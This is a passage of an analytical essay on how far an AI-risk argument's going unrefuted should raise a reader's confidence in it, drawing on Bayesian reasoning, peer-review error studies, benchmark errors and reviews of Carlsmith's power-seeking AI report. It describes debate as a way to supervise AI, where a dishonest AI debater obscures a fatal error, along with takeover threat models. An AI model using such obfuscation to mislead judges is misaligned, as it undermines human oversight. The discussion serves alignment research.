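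The ceiling limits the likelihood ratio, and how far a given ratio moves a reader depends on their starting probability. A ratio of 3.3 takes a reader from 10% to 27%, from 40% to 69%, or from 90% to 97%. Readers rarely have good grounds for a starting probability. Ord and colleagues treat retractions as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws in published papers. In a large biomedical database, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model they cite puts the rate at between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. So the number of known flaws in that literature probably reflects how hard people looked more than how many flaws there are. Retraction rates also can't justify a high starting probability for an AI risk argument, since such an argument can be seriously flawed without anyone retracting it.

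### A hundred experts with one objection

A commenter on *The failure of counter-arguments argument* told Armstrong that if a hundred experts make the same flawed objection to an argument, the argument should gain rapidly less support from each one after the first few. Armstrong disagreed because he thought the repetition would be a sign that the experts couldn't find anything better. The commenter replied that they might all have made an objection that was obvious but not quite right, and felt no need to look further, so the argument could still have a less obvious problem.

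The two of them disagree about how many of the experts kept looking. If all hundred set aside the obvious objection and kept searching independently, each with a 20% chance of finding a real flaw, their failure to find one would make the argument almost certainly sound. If only five kept searching this way, the reader should raise her probability that the argument is sound from 0.40 to 0.67. If all of them stopped at the obvious objection, and it would have occurred to them whether or not the argument had a flaw, she should stay at 0.40.

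The repetition supports the commenter's reading. People who search widely and independently usually find different objections, including different mistaken ones. If a hundred experts make the same mistake, that suggests they stopped searching early or share a blind spot. Armstrong's reading would be right if the experts had heard the reply to their objection, accepted it and kept looking for others. What the critics published next sometimes shows whether they did.

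The experts may have failed to find a better objection because there was none, or because they lacked the ability to find it. If they lacked the ability, d was low all along and their failure is weak evidence.

A reader can also overcount by crediting the original argument again each time somebody defends it. Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's replies to Karnofsky, for example, mostly repeated older points. Someone who has just read such a reply may feel that the case has grown stronger because its best points are fresh in her mind, but she already counted those points when she first met the argument, and the only new evidence is that the objection failed.

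### Objections that nobody has settled

The formula treats the search as having two outcomes, refuted and unrefuted, but an unrefuted argument may still face a serious objection that its proponents haven't answered. The gaps Grace identifies in the basic case are objections of this kind. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a search for objections to a flawed argument ends in a refutation 20% of the time, in a serious unanswered objection 50% of the time and in no serious objection 30% of the time, and that the figures for a sound argument are 0%, 40% and 60%.

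A reader who hears only that the argument is unrefuted should use a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises her credence in it from 0.40 to 0.45. If she learns that the search turned up nothing serious, the ratio is 0.6/0.3, and her credence should rise to 0.57. If she learns that a serious objection still stands, the ratio is 0.4/0.5, and her credence should fall to 0.35. Her credence in an unrefuted argument can therefore rise or fall depending on what the critics found, so she needs to know what that was.

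### The No Alternatives Argument

Physicists were fairly sure from the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, decades before experimenters at the CERN laboratory found it, because there seemed to be no other way to make particle physics consistent. Many of them trust string theory, a proposed unified account of all the forces, partly because attempts to find a comparable rival have failed. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether a failure of this sort can support a theory when no experiment can yet test it. A theory about particles makes no prediction about how physicists will fare in looking for rivals, so the evidence must bear on the theory indirectly. They use four variables:

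- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it is consistent with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have looked hard for an alternative and haven't found one.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about some future experiments.
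- Difficulty: how hard the problem is, given the scientists' cleverness and their mathematical, computational and experimental resources.

Few alternatives would make it likelier that scientists find none. Few alternatives would also make it likelier that the theory they did find is adequate, since they have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from among several that fit the data. Y therefore connects F with T. Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

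1. For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the scientists' failure to find one makes no further difference to the probability of T.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem.
3. At a given difficulty, a larger number of alternatives never makes F more likely. With a given number of alternatives, greater difficulty never makes F less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes T more likely.
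5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both possible, such that the smaller one makes T strictly more likely and, at some level of difficulty, makes F strictly more likely too.

From these they prove that P(T | F) > P(T), so failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof is short. Let y(i) be the probability that exactly i alternatives exist, and t(i) the probability of T in that case. Let q(j) be the probability that the problem has difficulty j, and f(i, j) the probability of F with i alternatives and difficulty j. Then

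P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ q(j) y(i) y(k) [t(i) − t(k)] [f(i, j) − f(k, j)],

where the sum runs over every i, j and k. If i is smaller than k, assumptions 3 and 4 prevent either bracket from being negative. If i is larger, they prevent either from being positive. The product is never negative, and assumption 5 supplies a case where it is positive. A second theorem extends the result to a skeptic who thinks that there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain of it.

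The theorem shows that confidence should rise, but not by how much. In a post for Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid and colleagues say that the rise may be substantial or "only a tiny little bit". They also warn in their paper that scientists may fail to find an alternative because few exist or because the problem is too hard for them, and that the failure may support the second explanation more than it supports the theory.

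Suppose, for example, that a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many. It has a 60% chance of being adequate if it has none and a 40% chance if it has many. There is also an even chance that the problem is hard. If many alternatives exist, scientists fail to find one 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. If they look and find none, the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 50% to 53%, while the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 61%. A reader who commented on the blog post made the same point with the example of a cave dweller who can think of no explanation for day and night except that the sun moves around him, which reflects his own limits more than the facts about the solar system.

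Dawid and colleagues use track records to decide between the two explanations. If scientists in a research programme have repeatedly found theories that went on to predict new results correctly, they probably weren't choosing from a huge number of rivals that fitted the data equally well. The next theory in the programme is then more likely to have few alternatives. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) lists this as one of three arguments that Dawid combines. The third is that a theory sometimes explains things that nobody designed it to explain. Significant support requires at least two of the three together. Even then, *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) stresses that "confirmation" here means only a rise in probability, and that the theory still needs testing.

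### Applying it to flaws

A search for flaws has nearly the same structure. The AI risk argument takes the place of the theory, and its flaws, found or not, take the place of the alternatives. F becomes the fact that nobody has refuted the argument, and T becomes the claim that it is sound. Difficulty covers how hard a flaw would be to spot and how capable the critics are. The theorem then implies that the lack of a refutation is evidence that the argument is sound, provided the critics had some chance of succeeding.

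The comparison is imperfect in several ways, some of which help the proponent. A theory may still be true after a rival is discovered, since the rival may be wrong, but a flaw by definition makes an argument unsound. Assumption 4 needs no defence here for the same reason. An argument is sound if and only if it has no flaws, so having more flaws can't make soundness more likely.

Soundness also competes better with difficulty as an explanation than a theory's adequacy does. If nobody ever wrongly judges a sound argument refuted, a sound argument is certain to remain unrefuted, so no other explanation of unrefuted status, including the difficulty of the search, can gain probability by a larger factor. But difficulty still reduces what soundness gains. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether each critic has a 5% or a 35% chance of demonstrating a flaw, and thinks the two equally likely. The average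 is 20%, as before, but twenty failures now raise her probability that the argument is sound from 0.40 to 0.79 instead of 0.98. She should also conclude that if there is a flaw, it is almost certainly one that each critic has only a 5% chance of finding, so she should expect less from another twenty failures. The 30% of flaws that no critic can see are an extreme case, with a chance of zero instead of 5%.

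Assumption 2 is less believable for flaws than for alternatives. A long argument full of loosely defined terms has more places for a flaw and is also harder to check.

How much an unrefuted argument should gain also depends on what counts as one argument. Dawid and colleagues treat theories that differ only in detail as a single theory. They point out that physicists were confident of the general Higgs mechanism without much trust in any particular version of it. Proponents of AI risk may likewise trust a general argument while critics refute particular versions. This is legitimate if the general argument had definite content from the start. If proponents settle on its content only after each objection, critics never had a chance to refute it, so its survival is not evidence for it.

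The largest difference is in track records. Dawid and colleagues consider extending their argument to philosophy, where people often defend a view by saying that nobody has found another consistent one. They think this could work in principle, but philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing, so nobody can say how strong the support is. Arguments about superhuman AI have much the same problem for now, because nobody can count how many similar arguments turned out to be right. Measured rates at which readers find known errors could still help estimate d.

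### Criticisms of the No Alternatives Argument

Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, shows that the theorem doesn't need assumption 2 by proving a more general version in which the number of alternatives may depend on how complex the problem is. This version also suits flaws in arguments, since long arguments probably have more flaws, and ones that are harder to find. When r is 0, a sound argument always stays unrefuted, so even without the theorem, a lack of refutation can't make an argument less likely to be sound. The dependence on complexity can still make the gain much smaller.

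In *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Philippe van Basshuysen attacks assumptions 4 and 5 from the standpoint of an empiricist who thinks that only evidence within a theory's own domain can support it. He asks why a theory's probability should depend on how many rivals it has. Scientists don't pick theories at random, so there is no reason to give a theory with nine unknown rivals a one-in-ten chance. If the number of rivals matters because scientists chose this theory and are fairly good at choosing, the argument already relies on evidence from outside the theory's domain, the kind of evidence it was supposed to justify. He concludes that the proof can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept such evidence, though he grants that it explains why scientists find the reasoning attractive.

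This objection seems right about what the proof can achieve, since the link between rivals and truth is an assumption. It has little force against the version about flaws, where the corresponding link is true by definition.

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses each have a probability of 10%, and exactly one is true. The first five imply some background hypothesis, and the other five imply that it is false. Scientists then rule out the first. The background hypothesis falls from 50% to about 44%, and van Basshuysen argues that this should count against the four remaining hypotheses that imply it. On his calculation, each of the four ends up slightly below 10%, so losing a rival has made them less likely. But the calculation counts the same evidence twice. The background hypothesis fell only because scientists ruled out the first hypothesis. Ordinary updating on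 that fact already accounts for the fall, and it raises each of the nine survivors to about 11%.

The more damaging criticism is that the No Alternatives Argument may raise a theory's probability only negligibly. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, accepts that a Bayesian can call any rise in probability confirmation, however tiny. But Dawid wants to show that physicists can reasonably place considerable trust in untested theories, which requires a more than negligible rise, and the theorem can't guarantee one. Menon concludes that if Dawid's larger project succeeds, it must do so without this formal argument. In an addendum, he also rejects the analogy between the No Alternatives Argument and Eva and Hartmann's argument that a lack of reasons for a claim can be a reason against it.

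Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, reads Menon as saying that the rise in confidence is significant only for someone who starts with contrived beliefs about the number of alternatives. He replies that the required beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. That reply may work for string theory, if physics is such a field, but it helps AI risk arguments less. A reader who wants a large gain for one of them needs some other reason to think that critics would have found a flaw if there were one.

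### From soundness to the conclusion

What most readers want to know is how likely a catastrophe is. Let C be the argument's conclusion. The formula from Ord and colleagues' *Probing the Improbable* gives

P(C) = P(C | sound) P(sound) + P(C | flawed) P(flawed).

Suppose a reader thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if the argument is sound and 10% likely if it is flawed. If she first thinks the argument is 40% likely to be sound, her probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.26. Twenty critics then fail to refute the argument. Because 30% of possible flaws are invisible to them, she raises her probability that it is sound only to 0.69. Her probability of catastrophe becomes 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.31, or about 0.38, so a 29-point gain in soundness adds only about 12 points to the conclusion. Twenty fully independent critics would have raised it only to 0.49, and no number of failed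 objections could raise it above 0.50, because she thinks catastrophe is only 50% likely even if the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate that is already moderately high, perhaps moving it from 10% to 10.001%. An AI risk argument may give a moderately high estimate, but the chance that it is flawed is far from small. The reader starts with a 0.26 probability of catastrophe, of which 0.06 comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. That possibility also keeps her total at about half of the argument's estimate.

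This step assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the critics' failure changes only P(sound) and not the two conditional probabilities. A flaw that twenty capable critics missed is likely to be subtle, and an argument with a subtle flaw may still be close to a good one. If the reader therefore thinks catastrophe is 20% likely in the flawed case, her final probability of catastrophe is 41%. But if the flaw lies in a view of intelligence that every version of the argument shares, it may also undermine other arguments for the same conclusion, and she should lower her probability of catastrophe in the flawed case.

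Ord and colleagues recommend offering a second, independent argument for the same conclusion, because it is less likely that both are flawed than that one is. Suppose two independent arguments each have a 69% chance of being sound, and catastrophe is 50% likely if at least one is sound. The chance that both are flawed is 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10%, and the probability of catastrophe is about 46%, compared with 38% for one argument alone. An argument about misuse and an argument about machine goals may be nearly independent. Two arguments that both assume superhuman systems will seek control are far from independent, because a flaw in that premise would defeat both.

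## How often do competent readers find the flaw?

The worked examples so far assumed, for illustration, that each critic had a 20% chance of demonstrating a flaw. Medical researchers have measured a closely related rate by putting errors into a manuscript, sending it to a journal's regular reviewers and counting how many of the errors the reviewers mention. Because the researchers wrote the errors, they know how many there were to find.

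### Errors planted in medical papers

Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended accepting the manuscript.

In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers, made some sign their reports, and didn't tell one group that it was part of a study. None of this significantly affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found.

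The largest of these experiments used three papers and 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, another medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and found that training helped only slightly. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two.

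A competent reader with the whole paper found a given serious error about 25% to 33% of the time. If three such readers worked independently, each with a 30% chance of finding the error, all three would miss it about a third of the time (0.7^3 = 0.34).

A critic needs to find only one serious error to discredit a paper, and these papers each had eight to ten. If every *BMJ* reviewer had had the same independent 29% chance of spotting each of the nine errors in the first paper, only about 5% would have missed them all. The true share was probably higher, because the number of errors found varied more between reviewers than it would under this model, with a standard deviation of 1.9 rather than about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently good at finding errors, and others found few of any kind. If an argument has only one flaw, what matters is the chance of finding that particular flaw.

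The chance that a reader finds a flaw also depends on the type of error. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to catch most major errors, particularly those about the context of a study. Reviewers of medical trials know to check the randomisation, but readers of an AI risk argument have no comparable checklist, and a mistaken view of what intelligence is seems more like an error of context than one of randomisation.

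Reviewers who rejected the papers also found more errors overall. They may have rejected the papers because of the errors, or looked harder because they already disliked the papers. If dislike made them look harder, hostile critics should find more errors than the average reviewer. Critics of AI risk can also spend years on an argument, while the *BMJ* asked for its reviews within three weeks. The experiments may therefore understate what a determined opponent can find.

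Experiments with planted errors may also overstate how often readers find flaws, because researchers can plant only errors they recognise, which excludes any mistake the whole field shares. The experiments therefore give no estimate of the share of flaws that every critic would miss, and that share limits how much credibility an argument can gain from going unrefuted. Naturally occurring errors are a slightly better guide, though somebody still has to recognise them later. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of real randomised trials.

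### Errors in mathematics that experts had checked

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests AI systems on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). When Epoch AI released the set, it estimated that 7% of the problems had fatally ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer or the code that checked it. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of them, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025).

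In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and said a thorough human review would follow. On 12 June it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the original 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". On the corrected problems, AI systems scored higher across the board and ranked in much the same order.

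On these figures, a problem with no known error in October 2025 had about a 41% chance of being faulty. Epoch AI then knew of roughly one in twenty of the errors it would later address. With a detection probability of 5%, the likelihood ratio for "no known error" is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the absence of a known error was hardly a reason to trust a problem. The calculation is rough because it leaves out any errors that Epoch AI fixed before October, and the 2% covers only the private problems in the three easier tiers.

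The hidden errors probably also distorted Epoch AI's estimate of what AI systems could do. In October it pooled every run it had from any system and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that further runs would level off below 70%, allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that about 20% were out of reach. Some of the problems that looked too hard probably had the wrong official answer. When able solvers keep disagreeing with an answer key, that is evidence against both the key and the solvers.

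In a smaller project, some checks caught errors that earlier ones had missed. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote that spring. Several contributors discovered mistakes when they had to write out a full solution. Contributors then read and discussed one another's questions, which led to more corrections, some of them major. An AI review flagged 16 possible problems, after which contributors made 12 revisions, mostly minor, and the project dropped three questions. Testing AI systems on the questions then exposed four more wrong answers. In three of those cases, GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, had given the right answer. In the fourth, the final answer differed from both the contributors' original and the model's.

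These contributors were capable mathematicians checking work in their own fields, and they wanted the questions to be correct. Even so, each new method of checking found errors that earlier ones had missed.

### AI systems as critics

The Leipzig review gives a rough idea of how reliable an AI critic is in mathematics. If each of the 16 flags concerned a different question, all but one led to a change. But most of the changes were minor, and a flag about a typo is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether a question is fatally flawed. If the serious errors were those in the three questions the project dropped and the four answers its authors corrected later, the AI review caught three of seven, and 13 of its 16 flags did not concern a fatal flaw. Epoch AI's first AI-assisted pass seems to have missed some errors too, since it flagged about a third of the problems and the final revision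 covered 42%.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty with conceptual arguments, because a language model asked to criticise an argument can nearly always produce an objection. Suppose a model reports a serious flaw in 90% of flawed arguments and 80% of sound ones. Its alarm would then multiply the odds of a flaw by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Silence would be more informative, doubling the odds that the argument is sound. A person therefore has to judge whether each alarm is correct. Epoch AI's reviewers could do this by working out the answer to the problem, but nobody can do the same for the premise that training will probably leave a superhuman system with goals its makers didn't want. The successes in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about how well AI systems would find flaws in an AI risk argument.

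The Leipzig results suggest that a proponent who ran AI systems repeatedly to collect thousands of failed critiques would gain little evidence after the first few. The data company Surge AI gave each of the 100 questions to GPT-5.5 20 times, and 52% of the runs were correct. If every run had an independent 52% chance of being correct on every question, all 20 runs would fail on fewer than one question in a million. They failed on 25 of the 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was correct in 15% of its runs. On the same assumption, it should have solved about 96 questions at least once, but it solved 44. Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro together made 40 more attempts at each question, which raised the number solved from GPT-5.5's 75 to only 80.

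Solving problems differs from criticising arguments, but correlated critics would produce the same pattern. Most of the remaining progress came from a different kind of search. GPT-5.5 Pro, which could search the web and run code, solved 88 questions with three attempts at each. After it and a slower-thinking version of Gemini had tried, only two of the 100 questions had never been solved by any model. Similarly, in Epoch AI's pooled FrontierMath runs, the only system with web search solved 14 problems that no other system had.

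Repeating a search still has some value. In September 2026 there were four Leipzig questions that no model solved, but weaker models had solved two of them in May when given 20 attempts. Between May and September, the best single-attempt score rose from 44 to 91, partly because the September models could use the web and run code. An AI search that found no flaw in an argument in 2025 may be worth repeating with a newer system.

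Formal verification does not remove the need for critics, because the computer may check a different argument from the one people read. A mathematician can translate a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean version with its proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code still reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

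Formalising an AI risk argument would leave the same gap. A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from certain definitions of "intelligence" and "goal", but a person would have to judge whether the original argument used the words in those senses. Müller and Cannon dispute the standard argument on this point, objecting that it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

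Critics sometimes know that an argument has a flaw but can't locate it. This problem came up in research on debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on tasks too complex for a person to check in full. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One might write a large piece of software while the other looks for bugs. If they disagree about a function, they narrow the dispute to one line, and then perhaps to which version of a library the software uses. The judge can check that fact without understanding the rest.

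Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported tests of this idea with human debaters and judges. According to the summary in BlueDot's audio edition of the post, a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by breaking it into 100 smaller claims, one of which is false. Bob knows that her conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he has worked out the right answer another way, but all 100 smaller claims look fine to him. The rules require him to challenge one. If he picks at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge will see Alice defend a true statement. Alice may not know where the error is either.

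Having Alice write out every step for the judge would not solve this in general. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI system to follow can become far too long when expanded into steps a human can check. The debaters can therefore explore only a small part of it, and the flaw may be elsewhere.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose changing what each side has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the example, Bob might give every step 99%, which is a fair estimate for someone who knows that one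 step in 100 is false but not which one. If Alice doesn't know either, she can't reliably pick a number that is wrong. When neither of them can find a fault in the numbers, Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. First, an honest prover can always win against a dishonest estimator if she can break her claim into smaller claims that she can solve, and if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect whether the main claim holds. Second, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is unstable. Some true claims therefore lose when stability fails.

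The proof's main results also assume that humans judge the smallest claims correctly, and they cover questions that have a checkable proof whether the answer is yes or no. In the second result, the prover settles on a strategy first. The honest estimator then develops hers by playing repeatedly against that prover, which a human critic of an AI risk argument cannot do.

An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which introduced an error into the main theorem. The last three of the paper's six authors found the error and corrected it by using marginal probabilities, the probabilities of the smaller claims taken separately.

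Much of the public argument about AI risk follows the old rules, because a proponent who says "show me the flaw" puts the critic in Bob's original position. Under the new rules, the critic could give a probability for each premise and ask the proponent which is too low and why.

The idea of stability is also useful outside formal debate. The basic case for AI risk makes a bad future about 51% likely if each of its three steps has a probability of 0.8, but only 34% likely if each has a probability of 0.7. The claim that a bad future is more likely than not therefore depends on a difference nobody can currently measure, while the claim that the risk is at least one in ten holds with either set of numbers. Longer arguments are more fragile, since 20 independent steps at 99% each give 82%, while 20 at 95% give 36%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of arguments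 that depend very precisely on combining many imprecise claims. An unstable argument may still be sound, but a critic's failure to name a false step in it is weak evidence that it is sound.

### From planted errors to disputed ones

In the medical experiments, the researchers decided in advance what counted as an error, and a reviewer succeeded as soon as she mentioned it. A critic of AI risk must also persuade other people that the flaw is real. Häggström still disagrees with Müller and Cannon about whether the standard argument equivocates, and there is no list of planted errors to settle the question. If a careful reader has a 20% to 30% chance of noticing a flaw, and competent readers accept half of the valid objections they hear, her chance of producing a refutation they accept is 10% to 15%. The one-half is a guess, and the true share could be much lower for philosophical objections.

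Journals also choose their reviewers and send them the whole manuscript. Almost half of the 420 reviewers in the Godlee experiment never sent a report, and the researchers could leave them out of the average. Nobody can similarly exclude people who didn't read an AI risk argument, because critics decide what to read and rarely say how much they read. Some critics have the motive and patience to do far better than a journal's reviewers. Others respond to a summary, or to the premise they already found least plausible, and have almost no chance of finding a flaw anywhere else.

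If the argument is flawed, 10% to 15% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a critic who has studied all of it will find the flaw. If five such critics work independently and none refutes the argument, the likelihood ratio in favour of soundness is between 1.7 and 2.3, assuming that readers never wrongly accept a refutation of a sound argument. This would raise a reader's probability that the argument is sound from 50% to between 63% and 69%. If 30% of possible flaws are invisible to all five critics, and the 10% to 15% applies only to the rest, the range falls to between 58% and 62%.

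Proponents of an AI risk argument could test how often readers find flaws in it. They could write the argument out in full, insert a few bad inferences into some copies, and count how many readers find them. The result would apply only to the kinds of flaw that the proponents knew how to insert.

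## Who has looked for flaws in AI risk arguments, and how hard?

The estimate of 10% to 15% applies to critics who have studied the whole of an AI risk argument, and in 2018 there were hardly any. That year Ben Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, told a London conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) that the literature was thin on both sides. The published case that an AI accident could derail civilisation consisted mostly of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and essays by Yudkowsky. There was also "very little substantive written criticism" of it. Many people had voiced doubts, but few skeptical experts had written a point-by-point account of where they thought the case failed. Five years earlier, when there can hardly have been more written criticism, Armstrong had attributed 70% of the argument's strength to critics' failure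 to refute it.

Garfinkel offered three objections to the usual story of AI risk. First, he saw no clear reason to expect a single system to leap far ahead of every other system and every human, as happens in the story. Second, researchers in the story build a very capable system and then give it a goal, but machine learning developers usually supply the goal or the feedback first, and the system becomes capable while pursuing it. Third, human preferences in the story are too subtle for anyone to specify, but developers already train systems to do other things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters.

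He said that none of this was decisive and that he wasn't a technical researcher. He also said that many people working on AI safety had unpublished reasons for concern, which no outside critic could have checked. He concluded that the field deserved more people, since he thought fewer than a hundred were working on the long-term risks.

Two years later Garfinkel gave a long interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) introduced him as someone who had probably examined those arguments as carefully as almost anyone in the world. He said he tended to work on several unrelated projects at once and had just begun a doctorate in international relations. If one of the world's most careful critics was examining the arguments alongside a doctorate and other projects, the total effort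 spent on scrutinising them can't have been large.

In the interview, Garfinkel also objected to the claim that most goals would give a machine a reason to seize power and that advanced AI will therefore probably want to. He replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has ten windows, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of open and closed have at least one open. Nobody expects to board such a plane, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Similarly, whether advanced AI is likely to seek power depends on whether the process that produces AI systems favours benign ones. This objection undercuts the argument but doesn't show that AI will be benign, and a proponent can answer that developers have much less control over a system's goals than engineers have over windows.

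By 2020 proponents were also moving to newer arguments. Garfinkel found some of these more plausible, but said that many had been written up only in a couple of blog posts from the past year. He had mostly examined the classic arguments.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gave critics an unusually clear target. His report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* divides the argument into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

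1. Timelines: by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over humans.
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unwanted ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures: some of these systems will seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage.
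5. Disempowerment: the failures will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He multiplied his probabilities for the premises and got about 5%.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probability for each premise. Twelve reviews are public. The reviewers, two of them anonymous, included philosophers, forecasters and people working on AI. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked nearly the same questions of 21 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The table compares the estimates of three reviewers who differed widely with those of Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

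| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

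The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Seven were below Carlsmith's figure and five above it. The reviewers doubted different premises. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise only 10%, Thorstad nearly ruled out the third and fifth, and an anonymous software engineer gave the fourth 10% because they expected early accidents to prompt corrections. This variety is roughly what one would hope to see from critics who search independently, but it also means that they didn't converge on any single flaw.

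Some reviewers thought the argument didn't justify such a low estimate of the risk. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praises the report but calls its 5% estimate much too low. He and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suspect that the report contains a "multi-stage fallacy", which means breaking a prediction into many steps and giving each a moderate probability, so that the product is small even when the event is likely. Kokotajlo's own figures show the effect, since his probabilities for the premises multiply to 44% but his overall estimate is 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, and their overall estimate is 1%. So a review can find a mistake that makes an argument understate the risk, which doesn't support the skeptics' view.

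Garfinkel's review shows how deep the better reviews went. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* allowed short answers, but he wrote at length. He thought the report blurred the difference between one AI system and a large collection of them. Thousands of people and many separate programs developed the International Space Station. If AI systems eventually do engineering in the same distributed way, the danger may come from how the systems are connected rather than how each one was trained. Carlsmith called this point important and useful, but suspected that much of the thinking would still happen inside the individual trained systems. Neither claimed to have settled the question. Garfinkel also moved somewhat toward Carlsmith's view, mostly because of a section on why people might knowingly use misaligned systems. He already knew the argument, having read earlier drafts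 and discussed them with Carlsmith.

Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% about a year after writing the report. The skeptical reviews may have lowered it, but other considerations raised it by more.

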